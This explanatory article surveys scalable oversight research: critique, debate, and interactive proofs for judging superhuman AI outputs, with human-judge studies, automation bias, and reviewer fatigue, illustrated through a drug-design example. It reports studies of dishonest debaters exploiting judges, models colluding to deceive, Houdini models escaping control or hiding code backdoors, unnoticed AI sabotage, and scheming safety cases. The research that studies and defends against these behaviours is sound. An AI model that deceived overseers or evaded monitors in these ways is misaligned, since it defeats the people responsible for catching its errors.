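Much of this research is easy to check, because a researcher can rerun an experiment or test the code. The overall estimate is much harder to check, because nobody can safely give the new system real power and see what it does. The agents have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about the system itself. If ten studies all assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as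 in use, and that assumption is false, then all ten are undermined, even if every experiment was sound.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and the mistake did little harm before experiments exposed it. But if reviewers approve a mistaken estimate of an AI system's safety, the first clear evidence of the error may be the system's behaviour after release.

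## Helping people judge answers beyond their expertise

The toxicologists who advise the release board know less about a new molecule than the system that designed it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task. Most of these methods use more AI, either a second system that looks for faults or two systems that argue in front of a person.

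### Critique, consultancy and debate

Critique is the simplest method. The drug-design system proposes a molecule, a second system lists what might be wrong with it, and a toxicologist checks the objections. A good objection narrows what the toxicologist has to check. If the critic warns that the liver may turn one part of the molecule into a reactive compound, the toxicologist can look up that reaction instead of trying to think of every way a drug might do harm.

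*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. Even as critics improve, they may therefore not keep up with improvements in the models they criticise.

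In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer. The judge questions it for a few rounds and then decides. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a comparison with debate. They usually assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

Debate adds an opponent. A typical debate over a question with two possible answers has four steps:

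1. The organisers assign one answer to each AI system.
2. Both systems write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads what the other wrote and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge, a person or a weaker AI system, picks the answer that seems right.

Debaters can take turns or write at the same time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both sides write at once in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second.

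All these methods send the reviewers arguments, which the drug company had kept out of the channel. The company could limit this exposure by passing the designer's formula to a critic in another compartment and letting only the critic write to the toxicologists, perhaps in a fixed format where it names a suspected fault and a test for it. A full debate needs a wider channel, because the system defending the molecule must be able to answer.

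### Why debate might favour the truth

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Their theoretical argument assumes two debaters who play perfectly and a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking.

A chess problem shows how a judge can settle a question far beyond their own ability. Suppose the question is whether White can force checkmate within nine moves, counting both sides' moves. With about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30<sup>9</sup>, or about 20 trillion, possible sequences. In a debate, the system that answers yes plays White and the system that answers no plays Black. The judge follows one game of nine moves and looks at the final position. If both systems play perfectly, White will checkmate Black if, and only if, White can force it, so the judge gets the right answer after examining one sequence out of 20 trillion.

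In complexity theory, a judge who works quickly and receives a single written answer can settle the questions in a class called NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is easy to check, such as the factors of a number. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more.

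Real debates are about claims in ordinary language, and for those the argument rests on a conjecture that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A system arguing that a poisonous molecule is safe has to stay consistent with everything the toxicologist can look up, while its opponent only has to find one inconsistency. If the system says the liver leaves the molecule intact, the opponent can point to a similar compound that the liver breaks down. The system then has to explain the difference, and each explanation gives the opponent another claim to challenge.

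Irving and his colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a simple judge program that saw only six of them. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% from pixels the debaters had chosen. However, the debaters could reveal only genuine pixels, so they could select misleading evidence but couldn't make any up.

The conjecture also depends on the judge. If people reliably prefer a confident tone or a familiar conclusion, a debater can win by supplying either one. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, and cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They also describe two recent attempts to train AI systems through debate, using the judge's verdicts as feedback. In one, debaters became better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge.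 In the other, training reduced a model's tendency to earn reward by cheating.

### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can also win by making an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

Suppose a system argues in 100 steps that a molecule is safe, and one step is wrong. An opposing system can tell that the molecule is poisonous, so the argument must contain a mistake, but it can't find the mistake. The judge has time to examine only one step. If the opponent picks one at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge will find nothing wrong. The judge could reject any argument this long, but some true claims may need 100 steps, and an honest debater with a sound argument would then lose too. The dishonest debater only has to produce a long, plausible argument for the wrong conclusion,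 and it doesn't need to be able to locate the mistake either.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply called prover-estimator debate. An AI system called the prover breaks its claim into steps, and a second system, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The prover then picks a step and marks its probability as too high or too low. They repeat the process on that step until they reach something a person can judge.

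The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. It can give each step in the 100-step argument a 99% probability of being correct, which is about right on average, since one step in 100 is wrong. If it treats the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes that the molecule is safe. A prover that can't identify the wrong step has little to gain by disputing any of the estimates.

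Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under a stability assumption, which requires the honest debater to have an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities. A chain of 100 indispensable steps doesn't qualify even if every step is true, because lowering the probability of each step by 1% is enough to overturn the conclusion. Several separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion would be more stable. No one knows whether the best argument for a superhuman system's molecule would have this form.

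People may also be poor judges of single steps. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Debate with human judges

Many early experiments tested people on questions about a story that the debaters could quote but the judge couldn't read, and debate beat consultancy. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage weakens when judges can see the text, so some of the benefit came from debaters supplying useful quotations. The drug company's toxicologists can already read the published research, but they have trouble understanding what it implies for a new molecule.

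In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. The participants gave an answer, went through three rounds with one or two AI advisers, and answered again. All the advisers were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had reference sources to cite.

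Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The difference was largest among people with mainstream views, who finished 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap came from consultancy lowering their accuracy by 7.5 points, while debate raised it by 6.9. Among sceptics, accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate, which could easily be chance.

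The consultancy sessions also show how easily one adviser can mislead. Participants who started with the right answer, and whose consultant argued for the wrong one, ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

Carro and colleagues used a much more recent debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and participants who were less likely to know the answer. Their topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people have barely heard of, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The experiment had five versions, with 507 participants in total.

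Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.25% to 48.75%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With only about a hundred people in each version, that final score alone could be luck. The debate group also began below 50%, so some of its improvement could have come from people with mistaken beliefs becoming unsure. The consultancy group began near 50% and had less room to improve in this way.

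Groups did better, according to the researchers' calculation of how participants would have done if they had voted. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each voter's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before deciding did not improve the results.

| Experiment | Right before | Right after | Still wrong |
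|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 29.9% |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 51.25% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 34.7% |

Reviewers with these error rates would protect a drug company poorly. Suppose 1% of the system's molecules are harmful and the reviewers are right 57.6% of the time, about harmful and harmless molecules alike. The harmful share of the molecules they approve would fall to about 0.74%, or to about 0.53% if they were right 65.3% of the time. They would also reject a large part of the harmless molecules. The reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, would reduce the harmful share to about 0.2%.

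Professional toxicologists should do better than strangers recruited online, and a board can spend weeks on a decision that these participants made after reading about 600 words. The board could also ignore low-confidence verdicts. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements met that standard.

### When people know the AI is usually right

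The drug company's reviewers would have more reason to trust their system than people have to trust a consultant that is wrong half the time, because they would know that the system is usually right and better at chemistry than they are. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in that position. They told participants that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%.

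In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer, questioned the AI for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, slightly below what they would have scored by copying the AI's answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, as in a very short debate. This made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

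The researchers then read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the AI had first given the wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI had simply switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, the participant had caught the AI in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. The AI's errors would have been much harder to catch if its answers had been consistent.

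In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read the AI's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The freelancers with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

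After researching the question, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some of the claims in an answer and treated it as support for the conclusion. That is confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits what one already believes. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Bonuses for correct answers didn't remove the effect.

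Ten other people answered the same questions with web searches and no AI. They averaged 73%, the same as people who had the AI's help, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen its answers. The group was small, and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Still, the drug company could reasonably ask some of its toxicologists to write down an opinion of a molecule before they see any AI system's assessment of it.

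Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and others found that people working with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either did alone. Bowman and his colleagues suggested that skilful cross-examination might be part of the reason. But the reanalysis found that, on the factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This fits a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, so it helps less as the AI improves. It may not explain the other half of the 2022 results, which came from reading comprehension questions.

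Recchia and colleagues' two studies used models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which gives people less reason to look for them. But newer models would also write better research questions and critiques, so the studies can't show whether people would do better or worse with newer models. The studies do provide a useful test for any method of oversight, which is whether it works better than just believing the AI. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had passed that test with a leading model that chose its own answers.

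### What happens as the gap widens

People can't yet test themselves against a superintelligence, so some researchers use weak AI models as stand-ins for people and study how the results change with the difference in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this with four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In each game, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to get past it.

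- In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis.
- In Mafia, a party game, Guards try to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Backdoor Code, a Houdini hides a fault in a computer program and the Guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, a Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company while the Guard tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

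The researchers played many models against one another and gave each a score in both roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's score is E<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal scores give 50%. A Guard that is 400 points behind has a chance of 1/11, or about 9%.

They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. In Debate, greater ability helped the judges but not the debaters, which is what a designer of oversight would want. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the side hiding the fault more than the side looking for it. This was because stronger models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, not because they hid it more cleverly.

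A large gap might be easier to cross in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, and five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

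Even the Debate figure may be too optimistic. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so a stronger judge may simply have known more of the answers. A drug company's reviewers would face harder questions as their system improved. The experiment also depended on the two debaters really opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

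Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak AI judge. In their version, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two.

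In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. When the critic named an input that would make a program fail, for example, the judge worked through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked much less once a critic was involved, and summarised its opinion as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings can't establish a rule. The two conditions also always appeared together, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

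The critic helped mostly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions, which is the mistake a release board worries about most. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suits a compartment, since a single short critique needs a much narrower channel than a debate.

The company would have to measure both conditions before relying on such a critic. It can test critics and toxicologists on old compounds whose effects are known, and watch whether the toxicologists follow up the objections. A critic that meets the first condition by knowing far more than the toxicologists may fail the second, because they may have no way to check its objections. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when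 the judge and debaters were the same model.

In one set of experiments with AI judges, the effect of debate depended heavily on the model. With no beliefs planted in the judges beforehand, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2. It appeared to fall from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that could be chance, and it fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Rahman and colleagues had better results when they gave AI judges the background and opinions of particular people. Those judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But AI judges may have already learned the facts in training, which makes them poor stand-ins for people facing an unfamiliar subject.

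Panels of AI judges brought little improvement. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference, and forcing panels of identical models to agree made them less accurate. In those panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models did improve when they deliberated, at least with seven judges. The researchers had also given those judges different personalities, so the improvement may not be due only to the variety of models.

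### Checking a claim piece by piece

A reviewer might not need to follow an argument if there is a test that false claims usually fail. Zhang and colleagues build on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. They call the result verification without transparency because the verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found its answer.

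The reviewer first specifies the claim, how much evidence is needed to accept it, and the maximum number of checks. In each round, the reviewer picks a check, the AI system supplies the details, and the reviewer carries it out. The reviewer accepts the claim once the passed checks provide enough evidence, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first. The system's persuasiveness doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on the results of the checks.

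To judge answers beyond their expertise, reviewers need checks that have a known chance of catching a false claim, whatever the system says. Suppose, for example, that a system claims to have multiplied two matrices (large tables of numbers), A and B, to get C. The reviewer chooses a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. The two always match if C is right, but match at most half the time if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of passing five rounds. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each round takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product in the ordinary way.

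Zhang and colleagues allow for a verifier who makes mistakes because they are tired or confused, whereas computer scientists usually assume the verifier makes none. If someone does each check correctly 98% of the time, and the system answers properly, a true claim is guaranteed only a 90% chance (0.98<sup>5</sup>) of surviving five rounds. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to fail by accident.

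The method is much weaker when a mistake appears in only one place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the mistake. Reducing the risk of missing it to below 5% would take 59 checks, because the organiser may pick the same requirement more than once. If each check were 98% reliable, a correct schedule would be guaranteed only about a 30% chance of passing all 59. The organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once.

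A synthesis route is like the schedule, since chemists can check its reactions one by one. Liver damage is different because nobody can list every way a molecule might harm a liver. That makes it impossible to say how likely a randomly chosen test is to expose a poison, and the guarantee doesn't hold without that probability. Zhang and colleagues leave the probability to be worked out for each application. They have also not yet tried the method on people, only in simulations where one AI model questioned another on hard science problems. The answers that survived the questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

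### Chess advisers who may be hostile

All these methods assume that reviewers can benefit from a system that might be working against them. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing this assumption in chess, where narrow superintelligence already exists.

A player faces an opponent of similar strength and receives advice from an AI system that is far better than both of them. The adviser wants the player either to win or to lose, and the player knows the probability of each but not which is true. The probabilities are set so that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it, so the player has to work out which suggestions to trust.

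A hostile chess adviser has to find moves that look good but turn out badly later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended terrible ones. It therefore needs to understand how people think about chess. A friendly adviser's best move may look strange, and a suspicious player will reject it, so the adviser might do more good by recommending a slightly worse move that the player can understand. Likewise, if a drug-design system's best molecules look bizarre to chemists, a cautious board may approve only molecules that chemists could nearly have designed themselves.

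Miller and colleagues would train the advisers by having AI systems play all the roles millions of times before bringing in human players. They want to know how likely an adviser must be to be friendly before its advice is worth hearing. If players did best by ignoring any adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, oracles would look less promising than if the threshold were 20%. The result could also depend on how long the messages are and how freely the player can ask questions.

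They warn that some situations would reveal little. A player who is about to lose anyway should try almost any suggestion. Someone choosing among ten doors, one of which hides a prize, should follow an adviser that knows where it is if the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 10%. Neither player has learned to tell good advice from bad. A drug company rarely has to gamble like this, because it can always reject a molecule.

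In 2023 a small group of players tried something similar with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (2023), an online report by the organiser, Zane, describes the first game. A player called Alex faced a chess program, advised by three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make him lose. Alex won. He said he found judging a suggested move much easier than thinking of one, so he concentrated on the moves and did not test the advisers.

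Alex was less successful at judging his advisers. At the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had given good advice for most of the game to earn Alex's trust, and thought he could have ruined Alex's position if the program had held out for another 15 moves. At one point the deceiver made up a warning that Alex's queen might get trapped, to put him off a move the honest adviser had recommended. Later analysis showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the made-up warning may have saved Alex's game.

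Zane's group played only one more game, this time with a beginner and much stronger advisers. The beginner ran short of time, captured a rook at a deceiver's suggestion, and lost. The honest adviser had insisted that the capture was a terrible blunder, but the advisers could not explain more than a move or two ahead in a way the beginner could follow. They fell back on general principles, which the deceivers could quote just as well as the honest adviser could.

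## Layers of human review and the errors they share

At the drug company, chemists, toxicologists and the release board all examine each molecule, and any of them can stop it, so a faulty one gets through only if they all miss the fault.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer missing a fault doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, all three will miss only 0.8% of faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

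Now suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to everyone, perhaps because they depend on chemistry that nobody at the company understands. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. The invisible faults make up half of that, so each reviewer misses one in nine of the visible ones (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). Together the three miss

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 10.1%

which is more than twelve times as many as before.

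| Reviewers | Missed by all, independent mistakes | Missed by all, 10% of faults invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

In the last column, nearly all the benefit of adding reviewers comes from the second one. One reviewer who never missed a visible fault would do as well as five ordinary ones. Each reviewer catches 80% of faults in both columns, so a company that scores its reviewers one at a time can't tell which column describes them.

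Adding readers can't bring the total well below 10%, so the company needs a check that can find faults they can't. An animal test that exposed half of the invisible faults would cut the total to about 5%. But someone has to make the molecule before it can be tested, so the test can't help with the board's first decision.

### How reviewers come to miss the same faults

Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same problems. Toxicologists who learned from the same textbooks and past disasters will look for the same warning signs, so they may all miss a new kind of liver damage. Hiring more toxicologists with that training helps less than hiring someone who studies how the liver processes chemicals, even if that person is a weaker toxicologist.

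Reviewers can also depend on the same document. Suppose an AI system summarises the toxicology literature for the board, and in 5% of cases the summary leaves out a finding that should have led the board to reject the molecule. Reviewers who read only the summary will miss that finding, however many of them there are.

The third cause is trust in the other layers. The board knows that the toxicologists have approved the molecule, and the toxicologists know that the board will look at it again. Suppose each of the three reviewers therefore checks less carefully and misses 60% of faults instead of 20%. Even if their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of faults, slightly more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

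### Automation bias

A suggestion from a machine can mislead every reviewer who sees it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A toxicologist who approves a molecule mainly because an AI critic found nothing wrong with it risks an error of omission.

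*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

With good advice, an inexperienced radiologist was wrong about 20% of the time, like the reviewers in the example. If three of them made independent mistakes, they would all be wrong in about 0.8% of cases. If all three saw the same wrong suggestion, they would all be wrong in about 52% of cases (0.802<sup>3</sup>), even with no other source of shared error. Three very experienced radiologists who saw the same wrong suggestion would all be wrong in about 16% of cases.

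This was a single experiment, and a wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer. The largest trial in Sánchez's review, a Swedish screening trial called MASAI with 105,934 participants, favoured AI. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. Reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76).

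The two results are compatible. An accurate system improves the average because most of its suggestions are right, and it does damage mainly when it is wrong. The average matters most for a screening programme, whereas a release board exists mainly to deal with the system's errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they would be with no advice. The article also reports that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check. A molecule that the company's chemists can't understand is very hard to check, so automation bias is likely to be strong there.

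Explanations sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation, so they are not a dependable fix. Warning the reviewers may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### When the AI is better than its reviewers

People often hope that a person and an AI system will cover each other's weaknesses and do better together than either could alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this hope by combining 106 experiments from 74 papers that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

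The human-AI teams did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over the people, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one group of experiments, people working with an AI system were less accurate than the system alone on one task and more accurate on another. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the system with 73%, and people advised by the system with 69%. On photographs of birds, the system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

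Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

AI agents carried out nearly all of this second review. To check its quality, the researchers examined 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from a different model family check a larger sample. They acknowledge that the two families may still make similar errors, which the checking agent could then miss.

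Another example is a trial of medical diagnosis described by Sánchez, in which physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4. They scored 76% on written cases with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These averages don't show that the drug company should dismiss its reviewers. Most experiments of this kind treat all wrong answers as equally bad, but approving a poison may kill people, which is far worse than losing the company money by rejecting a good molecule. The reviewers could make the average decision worse and still be worth having if they stopped the most dangerous molecules. But the company can't assume that they will improve on the system's judgement in general, because as the system gets better, they will become more like the people judging hotel reviews than the people identifying birds.

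### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is happening. The operator is therefore poorly prepared to take over when the machine fails.

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an AI system erodes the abilities the job requires.

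This can happen within a single day through approval fatigue, in which a person gets so many permission requests from an agent, nearly all of them harmless, that they begin to approve them without reading. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues give for this comes from developers' accounts of their own experience.

The drug company's reviewers would face the same problem more slowly. If one molecule in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who judges five a week would see a harmful one about every 20 weeks. A reviewer who stopped paying attention might have no reason to notice the lapse for months.

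In *Coding With "Enemy"*, a study of more than 100 people programming with AI agents, 94% failed to notice sabotage. In a version with a safety monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code despite the monitor's warnings.

Reviewers' fatigue can also affect the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may treat a person's approval as a sign of success and train the system on it. If tired reviewers approve output that is confident and easy to skim, the system learns to produce more of it, and the next reviewer has even less reason to slow down. They present this as a possible feedback loop and don't claim to have observed it in full.

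Loss of skill takes longer, and the evidence for it is more mixed. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the total, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. That group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

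How programmers used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

Two colonoscopy studies conflict on whether using AI erodes skills people already have. In a Polish study cited by Sánchez, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so some other change between the two periods could explain the drop.

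Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI support. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and examinations. Neither group showed a significant gain or loss of skill.

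The Polish decline amounts to about 27% lower odds of finding an adenoma. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one could have been missed. The comparison is rough because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps.

The programming experiment may be more relevant to the drug company in the long run. The company's current toxicologists learned to judge molecules before the system arrived, but their successors will learn while it does much of the work and may never become as good at finding faults.

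### Oversight in a safety case and in law

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming. Part of the argument is that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. In tests, the model did not appear to be that stealthy.

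*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month examination of the safety case, which found that the effectiveness of human oversight was "asserted, not demonstrated". The published case didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could approve it or how quickly anyone could intervene.

The reviewers also gave examples of ordinary oversight failing without any stealth. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that lost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The reviewers define severe financial harm as at least $1 billion, so only the first example qualifies. Both accidents show that a single bad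 change can pass a company's normal checks.

Comparing a model with an employee also hides some differences. Many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once and can produce more work than people can review. If the model helps write the programs that monitor it, those programs are no longer an independent layer.

Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from public documents and couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. Google DeepMind had itself listed several of the same weaknesses. The review shows that the argument lacks evidence for one of its main assumptions, but not that oversight at Google fails.

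The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of trouble;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
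- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

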